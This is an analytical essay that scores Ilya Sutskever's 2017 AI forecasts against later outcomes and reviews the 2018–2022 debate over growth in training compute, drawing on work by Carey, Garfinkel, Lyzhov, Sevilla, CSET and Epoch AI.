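OpenAI had seen this in its own work on Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. It trained a program by self-play, in which the program plays against copies of itself and training reinforces the choices that lead to wins. The program had a very small network and played only the one-against-one version, but every experiment used more than 1,000 processor cores. Adding more hardware improved its play. Sutskever expected to master that version within a month, but it took two. On August 11, the program beat the world's best one-on-one players.

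OpenAI had been looking for cheap computing before this. In September 2016, Microsoft offered it $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, according to the compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. But Sutskever's view of what computing was for changed later. In early 2016 he thought clusters helped people who had ideas, and after the Dota work he thought they determined which ideas anyone could test.

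### The argument from the length of an experiment

On July 12, 2017, Sutskever set out the case in an email headed "The business of building AGI." He wrote that the simplest early idea in AI, neural networks, had been right all along and had needed modern hardware to work. Breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. He put this down to the way researchers work: if a run takes longer, they can't keep the whole problem in mind and improve on it, and if it takes less time, they switch to a bigger model. His argument amounts to a formula:

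largest useful experiment = number of processors × speed of each × 7 to 10 days

Since the time is fixed, a laboratory can run larger experiments only by getting more or faster processors. OpenAI had 600 GPUs. Sutskever estimated that the Google Brain team had about 100,000 and Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000.

He still thought several key ideas were missing. Nobody knew how to build a system that could learn to count, then use that to multiply, then solve word problems. Researchers also didn't know how to make a system that was curious, or could find the deep causes of things, or could cope with situations unlike its training. But he expected them to find the right algorithms once they could run the relevant experiments in 7 to 10 days, just as physicists would work out the universe if they had a big enough particle accelerator.

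This is a stronger version of Moravec's 1976 reply to McCarthy, that researchers need computing power to try out methods and learn from the failures. It also explains how hardware can be the limit even when the missing piece is an idea. Sutskever was right that hardware limited what researchers could discover, but he underestimated how long they would be willing to wait. Training runs soon took much longer than 7 to 10 days. OpenAI's first GPT model, released in June 2018, trained for about a month on eight GPUs. The program that beat the world champions at full five-a-side Dota in April 2019 had trained for ten months. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model (2024) used 30.84 million GPU-hours on up to 16,384 GPUs, or at least 78 days. Researchers coped with long runs by testing their ideas on small models and using scaling laws to predict how the large one would perform.

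### Nine forecasts and their outcomes

The July email also contains nine forecasts that can be scored:

| Forecast | Due | Result at the deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples completely solved | End of August 2017 | Wrong | Still unsolved |
| Robotics completely solved | July 2020 | Wrong | Still unsolved |
| AI proves a long-unproven theorem | July 2020 | Wrong | True, at the latest since November 2026 |
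| AI consistently wins programming contests | July 2020 | Wrong | Probably true, with a first major win in September 2025 |
| Convincing chatbots | July 2020 | Roughly right | True |
| No chatbot passes the Turing test | July 2020 | Right | Chatbots have passed since 2024 or 2025 |
| Hardware ten times faster every year | 2021 to 2022 | Wrong by a factor of about 2,000 | |
| A real chance of AGI | 2023 to 2025 at the earliest | Not reached | Disputed |
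| AGI on less than $10 billion of hardware | None | | Depends on what counts |

In the email, Sutskever saw good reason to believe that deep-learning hardware would speed up tenfold each year for the next four to five years, a total gain of 10,000-fold to 100,000-fold, because chipmakers were building highly parallel chips suited to neural networks. Nvidia's P100, a leading chip for AI training in early 2017, performs about 21 trillion half-precision operations per second. Its H100, from 2022, performs about 990 trillion, a 47-fold gain, or roughly 2.2-fold a year. Measured from the V100, which Nvidia had announced two months before the email, the gain is only eightfold. The compute used in the largest training runs did grow about tenfold a year for a time, as OpenAI reported in 2018, but much of that growth came from using more chips rather than from the faster chips Sutskever expected.

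The AGI forecast depended on the mistaken hardware forecast. Sutskever wrote that in as little as four years each overnight experiment might use so much compute that there was "an actual chance of waking up to AGI." If hardware had become 10,000 times faster by 2021, a 10-hour experiment would have used 420 to 600 times as much computation as an ordinary 7-to-10-day experiment in 2017 on the same number of chips. Nvidia's best chip in 2021, the A100, was only about 15 times faster than the P100, so a 10-hour experiment used 0.6 to 0.9 times as much. Laboratories made their experiments larger by buying many more chips and running them for months.

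In June 2017, Sutskever promised that within six months a robot hand would solve a Rubik's cube, spin a pen or rotate a pair of Chinese exercise balls. Eighteen months later, Sam Altman told Musk that such demonstrations would come in early 2019. OpenAI showed a hand solving the cube in October 2019, almost two years late. The hand succeeded in about 60% of attempts from moderate scrambles and 20% from the hardest ones. OpenAI disbanded the robotics team by 2021, and Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who led it, cited a shortage of data as one reason.

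Robots have improved since then, but robotics is not completely solved. When the company 1X began taking orders for a household robot in October 2025, it planned to have remote operators guide the machine through chores it had not learned. Waymo's taxis, among the most capable robots in public use, still need occasional help from remote staff.

Adversarial examples are images that someone has altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies them. Sutskever reported that OpenAI's defence was starting to work on ImageNet and predicted that it would "completely solve" the problem by the end of August, seven weeks away. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested nine new defences from papers accepted at a leading conference, and broke six completely and one partially. In his email of December 2018, Altman was still hoping for image recognition that never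 made a mistake a human wouldn't make. Researchers have since found similar attacks on chatbots, using strings of text that get past a model's safety training.

The forecast about theorems was loosely worded. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP had already proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, by searching through possible proofs without any learning. Sutskever presumably meant neural networks, and none had done anything comparable by July 2020. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that this was enough for a gold medal, but the problems already had known solutions. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates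 from 1859. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records Alpöge's announcement. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain proof-checking software, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). AI had helped with lesser open problems before that, so the forecast came true at least slightly earlier. It was still about six years late, although by then the results went far beyond what the email had predicted.

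In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode performed at about the level of the median contestant in programming contests. In July 2025, a Polish programmer won a contest in Tokyo, with an OpenAI model in second place. Two months later, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, while the best student team solved 11. These two results are not enough to show that AI could win consistently, but models have become much stronger since, so it probably could by 2026.

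### Chatbots and the Turing test

The two forecasts that were correct at their deadline were both about conversation. In January 2020 Google described a chatbot called Meena. Human raters judged whether each reply was sensible and whether it was specific to the conversation. The average of the percentages that passed each test was 79% for Meena and 86% for people. Most of the public couldn't use a chatbot like this until ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but the email's forecasts did not include a public product.

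Sutskever also correctly predicted that no chatbot would pass the Turing test by 2020. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used a simpler version in which each judge talked to one partner for five minutes. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 22% of the time. Jones and Bergen counted this as a pass for GPT-4, although judges recognised real people as human more often, 67% of the time.

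The same researchers then ran Turing's three-party version with nearly 500 participants. When GPT-4.5 was given a detailed prompt describing what sort of character to play, judges chose it as the human 73% of the time, more often than the actual person, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Without the prompt, the figure fell to 36%. Bergen concluded that the models could appear human but might be less able to work out how to do so.

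Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, removed most of that help. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the experiment that human players received, had it write its own instructions, and added only a rule about the length of its answers. They ran the test in Finnish, which they expected to be harder for the model because it has much less Finnish text to learn from. In 36 games lasting 30 to 100 minutes, 17 judges picked the human, 16 picked the model and 3 were unsure. Many judges mistook slang for a sign of a human writer. The sample is small enough that the judges' true accuracy could be as high as about two in three, and Segersven and Henttonen note that some other tests have had different results. Still, the model did well over much longer conversations than in the American experiments, and without a human-written character. AI passed the Turing test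 about four to six years after Sutskever's deadline, depending on which version counts.

### AGI and its price

The AGI forecast had two steps. A single overnight experiment would use enough compute for AGI, given the right algorithm, in July 2021 at the earliest. Finding the algorithm would take another two to four years of experiments, which gives 2023 to 2025. Sutskever did not define AGI or say how likely "an actual chance" was. Six months later Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, which would be by January 2028.

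When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, Brockman, who had received the July email, said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). But he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Independent researchers quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* objected that the model's record scores depended on heavy tuning of prompts. Legg's latest estimate also implies that minimal AGI has not yet arrived.

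If Brockman is right, the 2023 to 2025 window ended only 14 months too early, which would make it a very good forecast, though partly by luck. The chips turned out about 2,000 times slower than Sutskever expected, and the algorithm came from somewhere else. Spending on a scale not predicted in the email made up for the slow chips.

Sutskever wrote that AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware." That must have seemed generous, since it was more than 800 times the $12 million he was asking for. OpenAI told Fried that it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs. At an assumed $30,000 to $50,000 each, 100,000 GPUs would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. The forecast may therefore be correct if Astra is AGI and only the processors for its final training run count.

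Sutskever's forecast looks much worse if it includes the hardware for research, earlier models and serving customers. In a 2025 interview with Fortune, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, described the computing she was building with OpenAI in gigawatts. Nvidia's chief executive said the same year that a one-gigawatt data center contains about $35 billion of Nvidia's products. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic has agreed to pay Musk's company SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026). That comes to $10 billion every eight months. Musk was closer than Sutskever on this question. In December 2018 he told OpenAI that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that it needed "billions per year immediately."

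### A forecast inside a funding request

The July email was also a pitch to a donor. Sutskever wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the following year. He also planned to grow the staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020. With enough money, he wrote, OpenAI had a real chance at "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born."

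Early dates and a low final price make such a request more attractive, and nearly every error in the email was in that direction. If the errors had come only from the difficulty of the subject, they should have been too pessimistic about as often as too optimistic. They amount to fewer than six independent misses, because faster hardware would have brought several of the other results forward. Even so, a reader in 2017 would have been wise to expect every result later than the email predicted.

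Sutskever's short deadlines look more like sincere overconfidence, probably encouraged by a run of good results, than deliberate exaggeration. Musk would see within seven weeks whether OpenAI had solved adversarial examples, and the deadline for Dota was one month. Someone trying to impress a donor would hardly choose promises that could fail so soon. The email is therefore decent evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believed, but not of how confident they were, because someone making a pitch has little reason to state the chance of failure.

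### Games or text

Sutskever expected the missing algorithm to come from experiments "in a competitive multiagent simulation," meaning self-play with many agents. In June he had called self-play a key path to AGI. He argued that the agents always face opponents as good as they are, so the task stays hard enough to teach them something. He also argued that self-play produces "something out of nothing," because a game with simple rules can have an immensely complex best strategy.

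Self-play is especially tempting to anyone who believes computing power is the main limit on progress, because it turns computing power directly into experience and never runs out of data. It can do this wherever there is a simulator and a clear winner. But the agents learn only what helps them win that game. OpenAI's Dota program could beat world champions but could do nothing else. OpenAI even hoped to get language this way, by putting agents in a simulated world and letting them develop their own.

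The first widely useful general systems came from predicting human text instead. Text records what people have worked out about almost everything, so a model has to pick up many skills to predict it well. Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and now heads Anthropic, gives two examples in Patel's 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. A model needs arithmetic to continue "two plus two equals," and it needs to represent what Mary believes to continue a story in which Chuck removes an object while she is out of the room. Amodei was finally convinced by GPT-1, which could handle a range of other language tasks after a little extra training.

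In OpenAI's own projects, the amount of compute used was a poor guide to which approach would succeed. GPT-1, which led to ChatGPT, took 0.96 petaflop/s-days to train, by the company's estimate. The five-a-side Dota program, which became a champion at that one video game, took about 770, or 800 times as much.

Some evidence for text prediction was already available in 2017. In April, Sutskever and two colleagues reported that a network trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews had learned to track whether a review was favourable, without being given labels for this. Google researchers published the Transformer on June 12, the same day as Sutskever's update to Musk. Text prediction would later make the most progress on unsupervised learning, transfer and language, three of the obstacles in his 2016 email. Nobody could have been sure of this in 2017, because self-play had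 just produced AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and text prediction had produced nothing as impressive. But a careful forecaster would have divided their confidence between the two approaches.

OpenAI changed course gradually. In January 2018 Brockman still described self-play as the credible path. By December Altman was reporting fast progress on language and hoping for short stories and a good dialogue bot within a year. Sutskever later told Patel that the approach behind generative models would "go really, really far," though he doubted it would be the exact form AGI would take. Part of the 2017 plan survives, because reinforcement learning has since returned as a second stage of training in which models practise mathematics and programming. However, this stage starts from a model that has already learned from human text, and it involves no contest between simulated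 agents.

### Amodei's document and Sutton's essay

Amodei wrote an internal document at about the same time, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis." He described it in early 2026 in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. It held that clever new techniques matter very little and that only a few things count, seven as he remembered it:

1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
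3. the quality of the data, which has to cover a broad range
4. the length of training
5. a training goal that can keep absorbing more resources, such as predicting text or winning rewards
6. normalisation and
7. conditioning, two numerical matters that keep the calculation stable as it grows.

This is a better theory than the one in Sutskever's email because it treats the breadth of the data and the training goal as separate requirements. By this theory, a single video game would fail the third requirement however much compute was used. But the list does not specify which data is broad enough or which goal will produce results first. According to Amodei, researchers learned that from experiments. Models trained on narrow collections of text, including GPT-1, did not generalise well to other kinds of writing. Generalisation improved only with GPT-2, which was trained on web pages linked from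 the discussion site Reddit.

The document's date is also uncertain. Amodei dated his hypothesis to 2017 and said that Richard Sutton's essay of March 2019 came a couple of years later, but he also said that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote the document, which would mean mid-2018. Without a public copy, nobody can check whether the original put as much weight on broad data as he remembers, or whether GPT-2's success has influenced his memory.

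Amodei's account contains no dated prediction from that period. He says that in 2019 he gave the scaling results a 50/50 chance of leading somewhere, far higher than others did. He also admits to several surprises. He told Patel in 2023 that specific abilities are very hard to predict from a model's average error, and that in 2020 he had wondered whether GPT-3 already grasped so much of language that reinforcement learning should come next. In 2026 he said that overall progress had gone about as he expected, give or take a year or two, but that he might not have predicted the specific direction of code. Programming has since become one of the main uses of AI, so he missed something large despite having identified the right causes of progress.

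In *The Bitter Lesson*, the best-known statement of the general view, Sutton (2019) argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods which use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. This happens because the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, while researchers tend to plan as if it were fixed. Adding expert knowledge is satisfying and helps at first, but its benefits level off. In chess, massive search beat programs built on human understanding of the game. Search combined with self-play did the same in Go 20 years later, and speech recognition and computer vision followed a similar course with statistical learning.

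The essay makes no dated predictions. It comes closest when it says that far more computation becomes available "over a slightly longer time than a typical research project." It recommends search and learning as the two methods that can keep using more computation, but does not say what a system should learn from. It praises self-play, mentions huge training sets only in connection with speech, and never discusses models that predict text. A reader in 2019 could have used it to support either of OpenAI's approaches.

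Sutskever's email is the only one of the three documents with dates specific enough to be wrong. The other two have held up better, partly because they contain fewer predictions.

Sutton does not think language models are the right application of his lesson. Patel put a version of his objection to Amodei in 2026, arguing that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet. Amodei replied that such training is meant to produce general skills, as training on broader text had done for GPT-2, and that the practice environments need not cover every task. Sutton and Amodei agree that computation beats hand-built knowledge but disagree about what to train on. OpenAI has also had to keep choosing what to train, even with far more computing power than it had in 2017. According to Kantrowitz,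 in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, it has shut down video generation and is concentrating on text models.

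## The measured growth of training compute and the dispute over its meaning, 2018 to 2022

In 2017 Sutskever expected much faster chips to make experiments larger, but he did not measure how fast experiments were already growing. In *AI and Compute*, a post that OpenAI published in May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold rise. Many readers took this as a sign that very capable AI might arrive early. Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, replied that nobody could afford such growth for long. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance at Oxford, argued that the growth was a reason to expect progress to slow. Growth in compute slowed at about the time the post appeared, but AI continued to improve quickly.

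### How OpenAI estimated training compute

Few research papers said how much computation they had used, so Amodei and Hernandez worked it out in two ways. The first was to count operations. AlexNet, the network that won ImageNet in 2012, went through 1.2 million images 90 times during training. Passing one image through the network takes about 0.75 billion steps, each made up of a multiplication and an addition. Training takes three times as much work as this, because the computer must also calculate how to adjust the parameters:

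1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion steps × 2 operations × 3

The second way was to start from the hardware. AlexNet's creators had reported that training took five to six days on two graphics cards, each with a top speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOPS. Programs never reach the top speed, so Amodei and Hernandez assumed a third of it:

2 cards × 1.58 × 10^12 FLOPS × 5.5 days × 0.33

OpenAI reports that the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. For a Google project that used one network to design others, they gave 22 and 31. Amodei and Hernandez aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough to measure a 300,000-fold rise.

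The largest system on their chart was AlphaGo Zero, a program from October 2017 that DeepMind trained entirely by self-play. Its training took about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, around 320,000 times as much compute as AlexNet's. That is a little over 18 doublings in 61 months, or roughly tenfold growth each year. Before 2012, compute had doubled about every two years. Most of the new growth came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

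In the post, Amodei and Hernandez wrote that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term," a much weaker claim than that it would continue. They added that past trends were "not sufficient to predict how long the trend will continue," that cost would eventually limit the number of chips, and that huge amounts of compute sometimes only expose the weaknesses of current algorithms. OpenAI's Greg Brockman was less cautious. According to Carey, he told a committee of the US House of Representatives, "We expect this to continue for the next 5 years," using only proven hardware.

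An appendix to the post lists important results that needed little compute. One is the Transformer, the design behind almost all later language models. It used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 1/20,000 of AlphaGo Zero's total, and so had no influence on the trend.

### Carey's calculation of who could pay

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated that the whole AlphaGo Zero experiment had cost about $10 million. He based this on DeepMind's reported hardware spending and on the price of renting Google's chips. The size of the largest experiments was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of computation was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. He concluded that the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, and compared this with what the richest organisations could spend:

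| Who pays | Most they could spend on one experiment | Time left from July 2018 | Limit reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest technology companies | $20 billion, about a year's research budget at Amazon or Google | 3.5 to 4.5 years | 2022 to early 2023 |
| US government | $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, as for the Manhattan Project | 5 to 6 years | 2023 to 2024 |
| US government, if new chips made computing 1,000 times cheaper | $200 billion | 8 to 10 years | Late 2026 to 2028 |

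Carey's calculation contains a small error, because it treats 0.97, the number of years compute took to rise tenfold, as the number of tenfold rises per year. With the correction, costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.3 years, which brings each limit for companies and the government forward by three to six months. The conclusion hardly changes, because a sum that grows this fast passes any budget within a few years. Carey also stressed that these were upper bounds and that the trend could end sooner.

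He then asked which milestones the trend would reach before the money ran out. One was the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years, the length of a childhood. With the median published estimate of 10^18 FLOPS for a brain, that comes to about 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the trend would pass within three and a half years. With an estimate based on Moravec's work, it was only 200 petaflop/s-days, which AlphaGo Zero had already exceeded, although it could only play Go. With the highest estimate, it was 7 × 10^13 petaflop/s-days, out of reach for decades. Because these figures differ by a factor of more than 10^11, the milestone gives forecasters very little help with dates.

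Carey took some reassurance from a simpler comparison, reasoning that if AGI was further beyond AlphaGo Zero than AlphaGo Zero was beyond AlexNet, it was probably more than six years away. This proved a sensible way to use the trend, since six years later, in July 2024, there was still nothing that most researchers would call AGI.

### Garfinkel's argument about returns

In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Garfinkel accepted the measured growth in compute but reached the opposite conclusion to most readers. He argued that people already knew how far AI had come since 2012, so if compute had grown faster than they thought, each unit of compute must have produced less progress than they thought.

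An observer who assumed that compute was doubling every two years would have credited five years of progress to fewer than three doublings, when there had really been 18. Each doubling had therefore produced only about a seventh as much progress as the observer believed. If growth later fell back to one doubling every two years, any progress that depended on compute would slow to about a seventh of its recent pace. Garfinkel expected such a slowdown fairly soon, unless something major changed, and expected people to be "underwhelmed by how far along we are when the slowdown hits."

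He pointed out that researchers in other fields usually treat fast-rising inputs as bad news. Drug companies, for example, worry that they spend exponentially more on research while finding new drugs at a steady rate. Anyone who wanted to treat AI differently had to explain why. One possible reason, he suggested, was that machines might do a large share of human work once compute passed a threshold set by the brain. But that argument would need an independent estimate of the threshold, evidence that compute would reach it before growth stopped, and a reason to think compute was nearly all that was missing. He doubted anyone could make all three convincing. Even if someone did, he thought OpenAI's data would bring the expected date forward only a little.

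Garfinkel's logic is sound only if the compute and the progress he compares belong to the same kind of system. Much of the compute at the top of OpenAI's chart had gone into playing Go, so a low return on it is weak evidence of the return from training on text. Garfinkel came close to this objection in a footnote, where he noted that OpenAI's figures covered only the best-funded projects and would be a poor guide to future progress if the compute available to a typical talented researcher mattered more.

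### What happened to the trend

Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added newer models to OpenAI's chart and found that the record for training compute had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten doublings in the three years before. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov estimated that returning to the trend line would have taken a training run 100 times larger than GPT-3's, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

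The replies to Lyzhov show how much such a chart can depend on one uncertain estimate. An earlier estimate for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, was 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would have put the trend roughly on track. Lyzhov's own figure was 2 × 10^23, and another reader lowered it to 6 × 10^22 because Lyzhov had confused single chips with boards that hold several. The highest estimate is 40 times the lowest, and much of the disagreement was about whether DeepMind had trained 600 versions of the program for two weeks each or had split two weeks of training among them.

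In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected data on 123 systems, compared with OpenAI's 15. They found that training compute had doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2022. When they restricted their data to OpenAI's period, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, so OpenAI had measured its own five years correctly, and the mistake was to expect those years to be typical.

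Sevilla and colleagues also proposed a reason why OpenAI had found faster growth. In late 2015, large companies began to train a few models with 10 to 100 times the compute of ordinary projects. Fitting a line across that jump makes a single step look like steady growth. Removing a hundredfold jump from OpenAI's 300,000-fold rise leaves a 3,000-fold rise, or one doubling every 5.3 months, which is close to the longer trend. Among the very large models alone, compute had doubled only about every ten months. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out these models by eye and then chose a threshold to match, so their evidence doesn't rule out a single trend that slowed around the end of 2017.

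Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser wrote the most pessimistic assessment, a 2022 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They found that if OpenAI's trend continued, the largest training run would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. Halving the price of computing every two years would delay this by only 11 months. Chips would run out even sooner, because by the end of 2025 a single model would need every AI chip in every data center for three years. Having ten times as many chips would delay this by just one year.

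Lohn and Musser were right that the trend was "likely to break soon," and they noticed that it might already have broken. They also predicted that future progress would depend much more on efficiency than on large increases in compute. This did not follow from their calculation, because their own figures showed that growth of fourfold a year would be affordable for a long time, even though tenfold growth could not be sustained. They estimated that a model 100 times the size of GPT-3, which they called GPT-4, would need at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days and cost about $200 million. Even a $2 billion run would occupy only 0.2% of the AI chips that went into data centers each year.

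### The extrapolation compared with GPT-4

AlphaGo Zero's 1,860 petaflop/s-days are about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Five years of tenfold growth would have raised this to 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP by October 2022. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch AI, which Sevilla directs, estimates that it took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, roughly 800 times less. If the extrapolation continues to each model's own release date, the gap keeps growing:

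| System | Released | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Tenfold a year from AlphaGo Zero (FLOP) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 6.5 × 10^25 | About 200-fold |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^28 | About 2,000-fold |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 8.6 × 10^30 | About 17,000-fold |

Grok 4, the largest known training run, used 5.8 million petaflop/s-days of compute, a figure that also comes from Epoch AI. Companies therefore came close in 2025 to Carey's middle estimate for a simulated childhood, more than three years later than the trend implied.

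The 2,000-fold shortfall for GPT-4 came from a growth rate that was too high and an unusual starting point. AlphaGo Zero had used far more compute than other systems of its time, mostly to generate games to learn from. Extrapolating from it at the correct rate of about fourfold a year would still have overestimated GPT-4's compute by a factor of 15. The remaining error, a factor of about 140, comes from the rate. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-3 gives 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, half the true figure.

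Epoch AI repeated the exercise with data that ended before GPT-3. It estimated growth of between threefold and sevenfold a year, depending on which models it included. A forecaster in early 2020 could therefore have made a reasonable prediction of GPT-4's size, but only with a wide range.

Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. At the same price per operation, a run 800 times larger would have cost over $80 billion, four times Carey's limit for a company. Carey was right that nobody could have kept up with the trend until 2023, but lack of money didn't end it. The trend broke around 2018, when the largest experiment cost about $10 million and companies could have afforded one far larger. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that experiments before 2018 were small compared with the hardware researchers already had, so they could grow quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10^22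 FLOP, researchers needed large clusters built for the purpose.

### Why AI kept improving

In the five years after the trend broke, OpenAI released GPT-2, GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Garfinkel's argument implied that progress would slow during this period, and there are four plausible reasons why it didn't.

The best explanation for the first part of the period is that developers moved compute to a more useful kind of training. The record for compute used to train any AI system less than doubled between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, while the compute used to train OpenAI's language models rose more than 3,000-fold between GPT-1 in 2018 and GPT-3 in 2020. Language models could grow so fast because they started far below the record, and they lost that advantage when they caught up. Epoch AI finds that growth in training compute for the largest language models slowed to about fivefold a year around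 the middle of 2020.

Better methods helped throughout, but they would have had to start improving faster to make up for slower growth in compute. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective compute grows tenfold a year, combining gains of 1.5-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from investment and threefold from algorithms. That is roughly as fast as OpenAI's trend for raw compute, but methods had been improving before 2018 too. CSET notes that by 2018 researchers could match AlexNet with a 25th of the original compute. If methods improved threefold a year in both periods, effective compute grew about 30-fold a year before the break and about 12-fold after it, which is still a slowdown, though a milder one than in raw compute.

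The third explanation is revenue. In 2021 one of Lyzhov's readers remarked that AI would have to pay for itself before training runs could keep growing, and asked who had earned back the $5 million to $12 million spent on GPT-3. Almost nobody was earning much from language models then, and investors and large companies paid for the progress made before 2022, so revenue can't explain it. Revenue does explain very well why growth continued afterwards. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

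Slower growth also gave companies time to earn revenue from AI. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the largest training runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the cost of Carey's $10 million experiment would reach $20 billion in 2027, nearly nine years after he wrote, rather than after about four years. His limit would be out of date by then because he had based it on the research budgets of companies that did not yet sell much AI.

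The last explanation is that a model's usefulness can jump when its error crosses some threshold, as GPT-3's accuracy jumped in three-digit addition. Progress measured by what customers will pay for can then speed up even while compute grows more slowly. This probably happened with writing and programming. But the explanation is hard to test because nobody named the thresholds in advance, and thresholds chosen afterwards can be made to fit any result.

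ChatGPT fits the third and fourth explanations, and it makes the CSET report harder to judge. Lohn and Musser had predicted that developers would put more effort into adapting existing models for particular uses. OpenAI made ChatGPT this way, by adapting a model from its GPT-3.5 series for conversation. But ChatGPT's success gave the company a reason to buy far more compute, whereas Lohn and Musser had expected adaptation to replace larger training runs.

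Garfinkel's argument also works in reverse. Compute at the frontier grew more slowly after 2018 than he had assumed, while AI improved at least as quickly, so each doubling must have produced more progress than the earlier record suggested. His inference was valid, but the growth rate he based it on was about to change. Carey's result has held up better because he calculated only a date by which the trend had to end, and did not say how capable AI would be by then.

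Brockman, one of OpenAI's optimists, was right that compute would keep growing and make systems much more capable, but he was wrong by a factor of hundreds about how much compute there would be. The systems of 2023 impressed people far more than their compute would have led Brockman or Garfinkel to expect. Neither of them had a way to infer ability from compute, so they could not have predicted how capable the systems would be even with a perfect forecast of compute.

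### Spending in 2026 and the limits now expected

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year, and chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year, which together account for the fivefold rise. Developers have published little about their largest models since early 2025, so the current record for training compute is uncertain. If compute has kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, a run of 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP should come in late 2027, five years after OpenAI's trend would have produced one.

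AI companies now spend more on compute than Carey thought possible, although not on a single experiment. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users. Most of its research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of models. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

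Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected in June that the largest cloud companies would invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Total investment in AI chips and data centers is approaching 3% of US GDP. In 2018, Carey had assumed the US government could spend up to 1% of GDP on a project the size of the Manhattan Project.

A 2024 analysis by Epoch AI examined what might stop training runs from growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest run that each physical constraint would allow by then:

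| Constraint | Largest possible run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Electric power across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays as signals pass through the network and between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

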